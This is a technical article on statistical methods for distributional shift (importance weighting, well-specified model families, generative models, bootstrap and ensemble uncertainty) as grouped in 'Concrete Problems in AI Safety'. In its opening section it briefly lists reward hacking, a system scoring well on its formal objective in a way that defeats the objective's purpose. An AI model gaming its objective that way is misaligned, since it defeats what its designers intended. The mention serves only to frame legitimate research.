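# Well-specified-model methods for distributional shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

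## What are well-specified-model methods, and what problem are they for?

Well-specified-model methods are statistical techniques for keeping a machine-learning model accurate, or at least measuring its errors, when the data in use differ from the training data, a problem called distributional shift. Each method uses a mathematical model of the data, and its guarantees hold only if that model is correct. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the grouping. The paper is about accidents in machine learning, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that arises from poor design. It sets out five research problems: negative side effects, reward hacking (a system scoring well on its formal objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose), oversight that takes too many resources to give often, unsafe exploration, and distributional shift. *Bringing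 Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) described all five as minor issues at the time that would matter for future systems.

Section 7 of the paper deals with distributional shift. The accidents it covers can happen even when the designer has written down the right objective, because there was too little training data, the data were badly chosen, or the model was not expressive enough. In *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), OpenAI asked whether systems can be robust to changes in the data distribution, "or at least fail gracefully".

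### The problem

A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones. The more serious problem is that it is often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions. Amodei and colleagues report that some of them saw this overconfidence while training such systems, and they expect the same pattern where more is at stake. A medical classifier might give a wrong diagnosis with such confidence that nobody sends the case to a doctor, and an automated controller might overload a power grid after misreading one region as short of electricity. A safety check that is itself a trained model can also fail without warning.

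The paper writes p0 for the distribution that supplies the training data and p* for the distribution the model is used on. An input is x (a recording) and the output to predict is y (its transcript). The designer has many labeled examples (inputs paired with their correct outputs) from p0, but few or none from p*. The designer may still have many unlabeled inputs from p*. For example, a company running a speech service has many recordings from its users but very few checked transcripts of them. Most of the methods below use such unlabeled inputs.

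Amodei and colleagues want a model that often performs well on p* and that detects when it is performing badly, ideally so that it can fall back on cautious actions or request human input. A model can meet one goal without the other. For example, a speech recognizer that marked every noisy recording as unreliable would be useless in a noisy room, but it would do no harm through false confidence. The first goal is to make the risk on p* small, where risk is the average loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) over examples from that distribution. The second is to estimate that risk, whether or not anyone can reduce it. One experiment that the paper proposes tests the second goal almost alone. It involves training a speech system on a standard dataset so that its confidence matches its actual accuracy on noisy and accented speech, even if that accuracy is poor.

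Without labels from p*, nobody can do either thing unless some assumption ties the two distributions together. Steinhardt and Liang (2016) give an example in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*. Suppose a model learns to tell images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1, and then the two labels swap meaning while the images stay the same. The model is now wrong every time, but no number of unlabeled images could reveal this. Methods differ mainly in what they assume about how p* resembles p0.

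### Likelihood, covariate shift and specification

The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability that a model with that value gives to the observed data. If a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses, a heads probability of θ has a likelihood proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Maximum likelihood means choosing the value that makes this largest, here θ = 0.7. For prediction, the model is a formula f(y|x; β) with adjustable parameters β that gives the probability of each output y for a given input x. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) defines the loss on one example as −log f(y|x; β), so maximizing the likelihood is the same as minimizing the average loss over the training examples. When the noise in y follows a normal distribution of constant width, this is ordinary least-squares curve fitting.

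Covariate shift is the assumption that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation of output to input stays the same, so p0(x) ≠ p*(x) but p0(y|x) = p*(y|x). (A covariate is an input variable.) Amos Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a model that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer from their smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk that goes with a given habit, at least if we ignore complications such as passive smoking.

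A model family is a set of candidate models, one for each setting of the parameters. The family is well-specified if one of these models matches the truth, and misspecified if none does. For example, the family of straight lines is well-specified for data that follows a straight line plus noise, but misspecified for data that follows a curve. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* distinguishes misspecification from overfitting, in which a model fits noise because it has too little data. More data fixes overfitting but not misspecification, because the best model in a misspecified family depends on where the inputs lie.

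Suppose the true relation is y = x², with training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2 and test inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2. With unlimited training data, least squares fits the line y = 2x − 2/3, but the best line for the test inputs is y = 3x − 13/6. Leaving aside noise in y, which no model can remove, the first line's average squared error on the test inputs is 16 times the second's. Covariate shift holds exactly here, since y = x² is true everywhere. The extra error arises entirely because the model family contains only lines, and no line matches the true curve.

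### Three ways to assume a correct model

Amodei and colleagues begin with importance weighting, which counts each training example in proportion to how much more common its input is in use than in training. The importance weight is w(x) = p*(x)/p0(x). Suppose that noisy recordings make up 10 percent of the training data and 50 percent of the recordings in use, and that nothing else differs. Each noisy training recording then counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times, and each clean one 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 times. Under covariate shift, p(y|x) cancels from the ratio of the two joint distributions, which leaves only the ratio of the input densities (the functions that give how common each input is). As *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) sets out, the average of any quantity over p* therefore equals its weighted average over p0. Weighting a model's losses on the training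 data thus gives an estimate of its risk on p*, and a designer can also train a new model to minimize that estimate. The method assumes covariate shift, good models of both p0(x) and p*(x), and training inputs wherever there are test inputs. Its estimates also become very noisy when the two distributions differ greatly.

Assuming a well-specified family makes the weights unnecessary. If covariate shift holds and the family contains the true p(y|x), the same member of the family is the best predictor under both p0 and p*. The remaining uncertainty comes from estimating that member from a finite sample, and a system that tracks it would also have some warning of where its predictions are weak. Amodei and colleagues concede that families are often misspecified in practice, and suggest very expressive ones, such as large neural networks, as a possible remedy.

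The remaining proposal in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" drops the assumption of covariate shift, which the paper considers very strong and untestable. The designer instead builds a generative model, which models the inputs and outputs together, and can choose what stays fixed. One choice is label shift, where p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. In an influenza epidemic, more patients have influenza, but the symptoms of an influenza patient stay the same. A fever is then stronger evidence of influenza than before, so p(y|x) changes and covariate shift does not hold. The designer can fit a generative model to unlabeled inputs by maximizing their marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the inputs after summing over the unseen labels. This assumes that the family of generative models contains the true joint distribution.

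### Which model has to be correct?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" groups these proposals under the heading "Well-specified models: covariate shift and marginal likelihood". Amodei and colleagues later write that the approaches "all rely relatively strongly on having a well-specified model family", meaning one that contains the true distribution or the true concept. This is ambiguous for importance weighting. Importance weighting requires the right input densities, or strictly only their ratio, which some later methods estimate directly. It does not require the family of predictors to contain the true p(y|x), although that is the natural reading of "well-specified" given how most authors use the term under covariate shift.

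The curve y = x² shows the difference. Test inputs between 1 and 2 are twice as dense as training inputs there, so training examples in that range get a weight of 2 and those below 1 get a weight of 0. Weighted least squares then gives y = 3x − 13/6, the best line for the test distribution, even though the linear family still doesn't contain the true curve. The method needs no labels from p*, only the distribution of its inputs.

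Suppose instead that the training inputs lie only between 0 and 1, while the test inputs still lie between 1 and 2. Importance weighting cannot help, because no training example falls in the test range and the ratio p*(x)/p0(x) is infinite there. But if the designer fits curves of the form a + bx + cx² instead of lines, the family contains the true function, y = x². With enough data the fit recovers this function, which is as accurate between 1 and 2 as between 0 and 1. The designer doesn't need to know the input densities, but must be very confident that the family contains the true function.

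| Method | What stays the same from p0 to p* | What has to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | the relation of output to input | the input densities p0(x) and p*(x), or their ratio |
| Well-specified family | the relation of output to input | the family of predictors |
| Generative model | a part the designer chooses, such as the inputs typical of each label | the family for inputs and outputs together |

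The history of importance weighting also counts against the natural reading. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the term "covariate shift" for the title of a 2000 paper, which Amodei and colleagues cite for the method. In a comment printed in the collection by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Shimodaira recalls that he introduced covariate shift on the assumption that the model is misspecified, and adds that with a correctly specified model one should ignore the shift when estimating parameters. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) gives the same account of his work, with the example of a family of lines when the true function is quadratic. *Introduction and Problem Formulation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on covariate shift, treats misspecification as normal because practitioners seldom know enough to specify a model correctly.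 So a correct family of predictors is more a reason to leave the weights out than a precondition for using them. Two years before *Concrete Problems*, Wen, Yu and Greiner made a related point in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions* (2014), that reweighting does not always help because the error on the test distribution also depends on whether the model class is correct.

On a more charitable reading, "well-specified" can refer to whichever model a method relies on, so the label fits all three proposals. That includes a density model, since estimating the density of something as complicated as a speech recording is a substantial modeling task, and a wrong density model produces wrong weights. But the label then covers quite different demands, and evidence that one of them isn't met in practice tells us little about the others.

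A designer can do without correct densities or without a correct family, but covariate shift alone is not enough. Shai Ben-David, in another comment in the same collection, imagines a training sample in which every label is 1 and a test sample in which every label is 0. One fixed rule could have produced both, if the training inputs all come from the region where the rule gives 1 and the test inputs from the region where it gives 0. Covariate shift then holds, but the training data are useless for predicting the test labels. Ben-David concludes that the assumption has real content only when combined with a restriction on the possible rules, for instance that a linear function approximates the labels well. Importance weighting avoids this problem with a different condition, that the training inputs cover the test region.

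Steinhardt and Liang's paper dates from the same month as *Concrete Problems* and shares an author with it. In their related-work paragraph, they draw nearly the same division, but more sharply. If the input distributions p0(x) and p*(x) are close together, they write, one can reweight the sample. If not, one can assume a well-specified family for p(y|x), after which only finite-sample error matters. "Well-specified" here describes only the family of predictors and is not a condition for reweighting. They call both assumptions "somewhat stringent", because reweighting allows only small changes and misspecified models are common. They do not list generative modeling as another way to handle shift, but they cite the same five studies that Amodei and colleagues cite against marginal likelihood, as evidence of the harm misspecification can do when a model learns partly from unlabeled data.

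## When does reweighting the training data work?

Importance weighting rests on a short piece of algebra. Write L(x, y) for a model's loss on one example. The risk on p* is the average of L when inputs come from p*(x) and outputs from p*(y|x). Under covariate shift p*(y|x) equals p0(y|x), so

risk on p* = ∫∫ p*(x) p0(y|x) L(x, y) dy dx = ∫∫ p0(x) · [p*(x)/p0(x)] · p0(y|x) L(x, y) dy dx.

The ratio in brackets is w(x), and the last expression is the average of w(x)L(x, y) over the training distribution. The step is valid only if p0(x) is above zero wherever p*(x) is.

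In the earlier speech example, suppose the recognizer gets 30 percent of noisy recordings wrong and 5 percent of clean ones. Its error rate on the training distribution is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 7.5 percent. Weighting the noisy recordings by 5 and the clean ones by 0.56 gives 0.1 × 5 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.05, or about 17.5 percent, which is the error rate in use.

Using the identity to train a new model is harder than using it to evaluate a finished one. Evaluation needs an accurate loss estimate for one model, ideally from labeled examples not used to train it. Training compares many candidate models and favors any whose weighted loss is low by chance, so the estimates must be accurate for all of them at once.

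### Estimating the weights

A designer rarely knows p0(x) or p*(x), but unlabeled inputs from both are enough to estimate the ratio p*(x)/p0(x). The most direct method is to estimate each density and divide, but density estimation is hard when inputs have many dimensions, and dividing magnifies errors wherever p0(x) is small.

In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (2007), Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues model the ratio p*/p0 directly, as a sum of up to 100 bell-shaped bumps centered on test inputs. Multiplying a candidate ratio by p0 gives a candidate for p*. The method picks the bump heights that make the observed test inputs most probable under that candidate, while requiring the weights to average 1 over the training inputs, as true weights do. Because p0 drops out of the calculation, the method doesn't need to estimate it.

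They compared several methods on nine benchmark datasets with 7 to 21 input dimensions, after creating a shift by making low values of one variable rare in the test set. On a scale where the average error without weights is 1, their method scored 0.94. The obvious approach, using two density estimates, scored 1.07, which is worse than using no weights. Another approach trains a classifier to distinguish test inputs from training inputs and uses its odds as the weight. For example, if there are equal numbers of each, an input with a predicted 80 percent chance of being a test input gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. One version of this approach scored 1.06. Even the best method's 6 percent gain was small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.35.

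### How much data the weights use up

Exact weights can still give a useless estimate. Amodei and colleagues warn that its variance is very large or even infinite unless p0 and p* are close together. The quantity to look at is the mean of w² under p0. Since the weights average 1, this mean is 1 when all weights are equal, and it grows as a few examples come to dominate. As a rule of thumb, n weighted examples are worth about n divided by the mean of w² labeled examples from p* itself. (This assumes that the size of the loss has little to do with the weight.)

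Suppose p0 is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and p* is the same distribution shifted by μ. Then w(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2), and the mean of w² under p0 is exp(μ²).

| Shift μ | Mean of w² | What 10,000 training examples are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 183 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 1 |

At μ = 3, half of the test inputs lie above 3, where a training sample of 10,000 has only 13 or 14 examples. The inputs that contribute most to the mean of w² lie around 2μ = 6, and a sample of this size almost never includes an input above even 5. The weights in the sample therefore vary much less than the true distribution of weights, and an error bar computed from them is too narrow. For the paper's second goal, a model that detects its own failures, an error bar that is too narrow is arguably worse than a visibly noisy estimate.

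Reweighting can also fail when the two distributions are close in every variable, because small shifts add up across dimensions. A shift of 0.5 in one dimension reduces the effective sample size by a factor of only exp(0.25), or about 1.28. The same shift in each of 100 independent dimensions reduces it by a factor of exp(25), or about 72 billion, so 10,000 examples are far too few.

In another respect the warning is too strict, because the direction of the difference matters. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), show that the mean of w² is the exponential of a Rényi divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that changes when the two are swapped. For normal distributions, the mean of w² is finite only if the training inputs' standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times that of the test inputs. Suppose both means are 0,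 with a standard deviation of 10 in training and 1 in testing. Although these distributions are not close, the mean of w² is only about 7.1, and 10,000 examples still have an effective sample size of about 1,400. If the two are swapped, the mean of w² is infinite. Cortes and colleagues calculate that the most extreme of m training examples then gets a weight on the order of m^0.99, even though all m weights should add up to about m, so a few examples determine the whole fit.

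Their experiment shows the same threshold in two dimensions. The training inputs come from two round clusters centered at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the test inputs come from clusters at (0, 0) and (0, 2). Points within distance 1 of the origin are positive and all others are negative, and the learner chooses among straight lines that touch this circle. When the training clusters had 0.75 times the spread of the test clusters, the weighted learner's error fell quickly as the sample grew. When they had 0.3 times the spread, the error was still close to 50 percent with 5,000 training points and varied widely over 40 runs.

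They also prove a guarantee for weights that have no upper limit but a finite mean of w². With high probability, no candidate model's risk on p* exceeds its weighted training loss by more than a certain margin. This margin is proportional to the square root of the mean of w², grows with the complexity of the model family, and shrinks with the number of examples m roughly as m^(−3/8). Halving the margin therefore takes more than six times as much data, compared with four times under the usual m^(−1/2) rate, which they obtain when the weights are bounded. They also show that some dependence on the spread of the weights is unavoidable in the bounded case, where, with some fixed probability, the estimate for at least one candidate is off by an amount that grows with the variance of the weights.

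If 20 percent of test inputs come from a region where training inputs never occur, the weighted average omits their loss, however large the sample. The true weights then average 0.8 instead of 1, which could help detect the problem. But the method of Sugiyama and colleagues forces the average to 1 and assumes that the training density p0 is positive everywhere.

### Weighting in deep networks

With large neural networks, the weights may have almost no effect on the trained model, even when the weighted loss measures the risk on p* well. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks (a standard design for images) to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each. They weighted the examples by class, as one would under label shift, with ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, and measured the share of test images that each network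 classified as dogs.

Early in training, the importance weights changed this share considerably, but after 1,000 passes through the data the two had no clear relation. On average, 82 percent of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label. Networks trained with the same importance weights but different random starting points agreed 78 percent of the time, so even a weight of 256 affected the predicted labels no more than the random seed did.

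An image's correct label doesn't depend on its weight, so the best possible classifier is the same at any weighting, which might explain why the weights had little effect. To test this, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5 percent of the training labels at random, and the weights still had little effect. Adding an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the effect. So did batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals, in another type of network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Removing examples of one class, instead of giving them less weight, clearly changed the predictions.

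*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains why weights eventually stop affecting the decision boundary of a classifier that gets every training example right. Gradient descent keeps lowering such a classifier's loss by scaling up its parameters. The loss on an example is then roughly exp(−s·m), where s is the scale and m is the margin, meaning how far the example lies on the correct side of the boundary. A weight of 256 changes this to exp(−(s·m − 5.5)), since the natural logarithm of 256 is about 5.5. As s grows without limit, the 5.5 becomes negligible relative to s·m. The examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss, and the boundary moves to where the smallest margin is as large as possible. That position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

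Xu and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, any bounded weights lead to this same boundary if the classes are separable. The remaining difference shrinks only as 1/log t after t training steps, and the weights affect how fast it shrinks. They prove a similar result about the margin for neural networks as the penalty on the parameters approaches zero. Early stopping or a strong penalty keeps s from growing, so the weights continue to matter, but they don't necessarily improve accuracy on p*.

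The slow rate is a reason to be cautious about applying the final result to ordinary training. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases, and the more extreme weightings took over 100 passes through the data to settle. Practitioners usually stop after three or four, when the weights would still have an effect, but that effect would depend on when the designer stopped. Nobody has a principled way to use the weights to choose when to stop or how strong to make the penalty.

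*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment with ratios up to 128:1. The networks converged to the same share of dogs after about 230 passes. The L2 penalty again restored some of the effect, but only when the training classes were balanced. Vo also tested covariate shift itself by merging cats with dogs and cars with trucks and changing the mix within each merged class. Every method, as well as a network trained without any shift, scored about 50.3 percent on the test images. This is close to guessing, so the test provides very little evidence about weighting.

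These findings apply only to training. A network's weighted loss on held-out examples is still a valid estimate of its risk on p*, however the network was trained.

### Remedies and their price

Most remedies make the weights less extreme, which reduces variance but adds some bias. The simplest raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no weighting and 1 means full weighting. In the example with normal distributions, weights of w^λ make the training data resemble a sample from a normal distribution with mean λμ instead of μ. At μ = 3 and λ = 0.5, 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 1,054 instead of 1. But the weighted data now represent a distribution centered at 1.5, only halfway to the one the designer cares about.

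The best λ depends on things the designer doesn't know, such as the noise in y and how wrong the model family is. Instead of choosing one value, Zhang and colleagues fit a linear model at each of a range of exponents and average the fits, in proportions computed from the labeled training data and the unlabeled test inputs. They prove that when the linear family is misspecified, the error of this average approaches that of the best mixture of the fits as the samples grow. The proof assumes that w has an upper limit, which is false even for two normal distributions of equal spread. They also predicted birth weights in US records from 2024 with models trained on 50 to 200 records from 2016. Their average came closest to the best result at every sample size, and full weighting came last of ten methods, behind unweighted training. The differences were small. With 50 records, the mean squared error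 exceeded the best in each run by 0.010 kg² for the average and 0.014 kg² for full weighting.

Truncation replaces every weight above some limit with the limit. This bounds the variance, but it undercounts the inputs that are common in use and rare in training. When Cortes and colleagues tried it on their two-dimensional task, it made no difference until they capped the largest 1 percent of weights, and then the results got worse. They expect truncation to help less when the large weights are correct than when they come from estimation error. Sorting the weights into groups and giving each example the average weight of its group worked better on the same task.

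Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, use truncation to estimate ratios that have no upper limit. They first estimate the ratio of p* to a mixture of p0 and p*. With equal parts of each, this relative ratio is 2w/(w + 1), which never exceeds 2 and so is easier to estimate. They then truncate the estimate and convert it back into w. When the relative ratio is close to 2, a small error in it can cause a large error in w, since a relative ratio of 1.8 corresponds to a weight of 9, and one of 1.98 to a weight of 99.

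The paper proves rates of convergence and reports no experiments. Its results require a finite mean for some power of w above the second, so they do not cover cases where the mean of w² is infinite. To match the rate possible with known weights, the method may need many more unlabeled inputs than labeled examples. In the least smooth case the theory covers, the number of unlabeled inputs must grow as the square of the number of labeled examples. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates remain biased and leave a correction to future work.

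Another approach is to ignore shifts that don't affect the output. Suppose only one of the 100 shifted dimensions in the earlier example affects y. Weights based on that dimension alone have a mean square of 1.28 instead of 72 billion, and 10,000 examples are worth about 7,800. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) try to find such dimensions automatically. They train a network to compress each input into a few numbers that predict the label. They then estimate the density ratio of those numbers and fit a weighted classifier to them.

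Jiao and colleagues prove that, with a compressed representation, the rate at which the error bound shrinks depends on the number of dimensions in the representation instead of the number in the input. With 20 input dimensions, a 2-dimensional representation, and functions with a smoothness index of 1, the bound falls roughly as n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/22), so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of about four million times as much. In experiments on six synthetic and real datasets, the full method had the highest average accuracy of four variants. The faster rate holds only if the representation keeps all the information in the input that is relevant to the label. If it loses some, the relation between representation and label can differ between p0 and p*, and covariate shift no longer holds for the compressed data. A more general bound in the paper includes this loss, but a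 designer without labels from p* would have trouble measuring it.

Doubly robust estimators add a second source of information. The designer first fits a pilot model g(x) that predicts y, and then chooses the final model f to minimize

average over training examples of ŵ(x)·[(y − f(x))² − (g(x) − f(x))²] + average over test inputs of (g(x) − f(x))²,

where ŵ is the estimated weight. The last term treats the pilot's predictions as labels for the test inputs, and the first corrects for the pilot's mistakes. If the weights are exact, the two terms containing g cancel on average and leave the ordinary weighted loss. If the pilot is exact, errors in the weights no longer affect which f is best.

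*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2026) proves a finite-sample bound for the estimator, which it credits to Kato and colleagues. The bias term is proportional to the product of the errors in the weights and the pilot. If these errors are 0.2 and 0.1, their product is 0.02, whereas in ordinary importance weighting the error in the weights enters the bound by itself. The proof assumes that the weight estimates are bounded and that the family of predictors contains the true average of y for each x. The second assumption is demanding, since when it holds, a designer with enough data could leave the weights out.

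## If the model family contains the truth, is any correction needed?

With enough data, no correction is needed. Suppose the true relation p(y|x) equals f(y|x; β*) for some parameter value β*. At any input x, the average loss of another value β exceeds that of β* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predicted distributions of y, which measures how far apart they are and is never negative. So β* is at least as good as any other value at every x, and therefore also on average, whichever inputs are common. Minimizing the loss under p0 and minimizing it under p* both lead to β*. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, give this argument and add a second requirement, that the loss under p0 must rise as β moves away from β*. Otherwise the training data cannot distinguish β* from its neighbors.

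*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) gives the original analysis. With large samples, plain maximum likelihood is best if the model family is correct, and full importance weighting is best if it is misspecified. At moderate sample sizes, the best weighting lies somewhere in between, and Shimodaira chooses it using an information criterion, which estimates the expected loss.

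### What weighting gains and costs

The earlier example used the curve y = x², with training inputs between 0 and 2 and test inputs between 1 and 2. Suppose y also has noise of variance σ². With unlimited data, the average squared error on the test range, excluding noise, is 4/45 for a line fitted without weights and 1/180 for the weighted line. Both errors come from misspecification, so more data does not reduce them.

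If we fit quadratics, a + bx + cx², instead of lines, the weighted and unweighted fits both converge to the true curve, so the only excess error comes from having a finite sample. Without weights, this error is about 3σ²/n for n training examples, or σ²/n for each of the three parameters. The weights are 0 for x below 1, so the weighted fit discards half of the data and has twice the excess error, about 6σ²/n.

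Even for lines, weighting helps only when n is more than about 24σ², because it subtracts 1/12 from the squared error but adds about 2σ²/n of variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, that means about 600 examples. The unweighted quadratic does better than the weighted line at any sample size where these approximations hold, so a designer who can find the right family gains more from using it than from weighting.

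### How much data plain maximum likelihood needs

Shimodaira's result is about very large samples, and it compares maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of itself. Ge and colleagues remove both limits. Their result uses the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves upward around β*, and thus how much one example reveals about each parameter. Write I_S for this matrix when inputs come from p0 and I_T when they come from p*. With high probability, the excess risk of plain maximum likelihood on p* is at most of the order of

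Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n,

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix I_S⁻¹/n gives the variance of the estimated parameters, and I_T gives the cost of errors in them on p*. In the quadratic example the trace is 3.

They also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor, apart from a logarithmic term in the upper bound. For any method, even one that knows p0(x) and p*(x) exactly, some true parameter value near a given point leads to an average excess risk of at least 1/50 of the trace divided by n.

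The result needs no upper limit on the importance weights, and the loss from a shift can be far smaller than with importance weighting. In linear regression with normally distributed inputs of equal spread, the trace is the number of dimensions plus the squared length of the shift, measured in standard deviations. For a line through the origin, a shift of 3 standard deviations raises the trace from 1 to 10, so 10,000 examples are as useful as 1,000 would be without the shift. With importance weighting, the same shift reduces them to the equivalent of one. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations in each of 100 dimensions raises the trace only from 100 to 125, but with importance weighting it reduces the effective sample size by a factor of 72 billion.

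The bound applies only above a minimum sample size, which in the 100-dimensional case is about 47,500 times a constant and a logarithmic term. This large minimum seems to come from the generality of the proof, because for least squares with normal inputs the exact average excess error is 125σ²/(n − 101), which is already small at a few thousand examples.

Other conditions matter more. The loss must be smooth, the training loss must have a single minimum, and I_S must be positive definite, meaning the training data constrain every combination of parameters. Ge and colleagues check these conditions for linear and logistic regression, and relax the single-minimum condition for a third model. In their logistic example, the inputs shift in a direction that has no effect on the label. The error bound still rises, because maximum likelihood does not use the fact that the direction is irrelevant.

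For misspecified families, Ge and colleagues give a guarantee for weighted maximum likelihood that requires an upper limit on the weights. Their proof that this method is the best possible covers only specially constructed cases, so it is a much weaker result than the one for correct families.

### Do very expressive families solve the problem?

Like Amodei and colleagues, Ge and colleagues hope that very expressive model families can overcome misspecification. They motivate their work by arguing that large models make the setting "approximately" well-specified.

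Amodei and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal. Even if the model family contains all Turing machines (idealized computers that can run any program), a finite dataset can only single out a program up to a certain length. For instance, 10,000 yes-or-no labels contain at most 10,000 bits, which is too little to choose among all programs of 20,000 bits. If the shortest program that describes nature is longer than the data can support, the designer again has a misspecified family. Nature might also not be describable by any Turing machine.

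This objection is correct, but a more practical problem appears much earlier. A family that contains the truth can also contain many other members that fit the training data almost as well but differ from it elsewhere. Suppose the true curve is still y = x² and the designer fits polynomial families of increasing degree, all of which contain it. The table gives the excess error on test inputs between 1 and 2, in units of σ²/n.

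| Highest power of x | Training inputs from 0 to 2 | Training inputs from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 255 |
| 3 | 4 | 5,884 |
| 4 | 5 | 151,805 |
| 5 | 6 | 4,160,778 |

When the training inputs cover the test range, each extra power adds very little error. When they don't, even the quadratic needs 85 times as much data for the same accuracy, and each further power multiplies the error by more than 20. With σ = 1 and 10,000 examples, the fifth-degree fit has an excess squared error of 0.0006 in the first case and 416 in the second. The family is well-specified in both cases, but in the second I_S is close to singular, so some combinations of parameters barely affect the training loss.

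In a neural network, I_S can be exactly singular. Suppose one pixel is black in every training image. The weights attached to it then have no effect on the training loss, so no amount of such data determines them. This is harmless if the pixel is also black when the model is used, but if camera noise lights it up, the predictions depend on weights that training never constrained. Bayesian neural networks average their predictions over many plausible parameter settings. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues traced the poor results of some of these networks under covariate shift to directions in parameter space that training leaves unconstrained. Ge and colleagues leave singular Fisher information to future work, so their theorem doesn't cover many of the large models they use to motivate it. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) derives the best achievable error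 for high-dimensional problems, but only for linear models.

Kernel methods are a useful middle case because their families can be very large while the mathematics stays tractable. Kernel ridge regression fits a function by least squares with a penalty on complexity, and the choice of kernel determines which functions are in the family. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues prove that the fit converges to the family's best approximation of the truth under p0 if the data are unweighted, and under p* if importance weights are used. If the family contains the truth, these approximations are all the same, and the designer should choose whichever weights give the lowest variance. They extend this conclusion to universal kernels, whose families can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

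Their simulation gives some reason for caution about that extension. They used a Gaussian kernel, a standard universal kernel, with training inputs centered at 0 and test inputs centered at 1.5. The unweighted fit was slightly better when the true function was a smooth curve, but the weighted fit was better when the true function was nearly a step function. A family can come arbitrarily close to a function without containing it, and then it has no best approximation for the fit to converge to. The theorem assumes that a best approximation exists, so for a universal kernel its convergence rate applies only if the family contains the truth. In any finite sample, the penalty also keeps the fit away from the most complex functions, so the designer is in practice working with a smaller family.

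Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, address this gap for a broader class of methods that includes kernel ridge regression and gradient descent with early stopping. They prove that weighted fits converge to the true function even when it lies outside the family, at a rate that depends on how far outside it lies. They measure this with an index r, which is at least 1/2 when the family contains the truth. For bounded weights and a kernel of moderate complexity (eigenvalues that fall as 1/j², with favorable embedding properties), the error falls roughly as n^(−1/3) at r = 1/2 and as n^(−1/10) at r = 0.1. Halving the error then takes 8 times as much data in the first case and about 1,000 times as much in the second. Liu and Guo analyze only weighted fits, so their rates do not show how much worse an unweighted fit would be. The rates do suggest that an "approximately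 well-specified" family can need far more data than one that contains the truth.

### Can a network measure its own uncertainty?

Amodei and colleagues point to the bootstrap as a way to track a neural network's sampling error. The designer draws many new training sets at random from the original, with repeats allowed, trains a network on each, and uses the spread of the networks' predictions to measure uncertainty. Amodei and colleagues suggest studying whether this method could estimate performance on new distributions.

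Whether bootstrap disagreement reflects the error on test inputs depends on the model family. Suppose the true curve is y = x², with training inputs between 0 and 1 and test inputs between 1 and 2. When data is scarce, bootstrapped quadratics disagree widely beyond 1, which correctly reflects their error there. Bootstrapped lines all approach y = x − 1/6 as the sample grows, so their spread shrinks to zero while their average squared error on the test inputs stays at about 1.34. The bootstrap measures how much a fit would change with a different sample from p0, so it doesn't detect error that all the fits share.

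Most tests on neural networks use deep ensembles, which usually train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, so these tests are only indirect evidence about the bootstrap. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues as the standard demonstration that ensembles "degrade most gracefully" as a shift gets worse. That result is relative to other methods, and the ensembles' absolute errors can still be large.

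For example, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares a deep ensemble with a single network and two alternatives that use fewer resources than the ensemble. The comparison uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The ensemble did best overall. On ordinary test images its accuracy was 95.2 percent, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. On heavily corrupted images its accuracy fell to 57.5 percent and the gap rose to 20.6 points. Disagreement among its networks rose to nearly five times its level on ordinary images. A designer could use this disagreement as a signal to call in a human, but could not determine the error rate from it.

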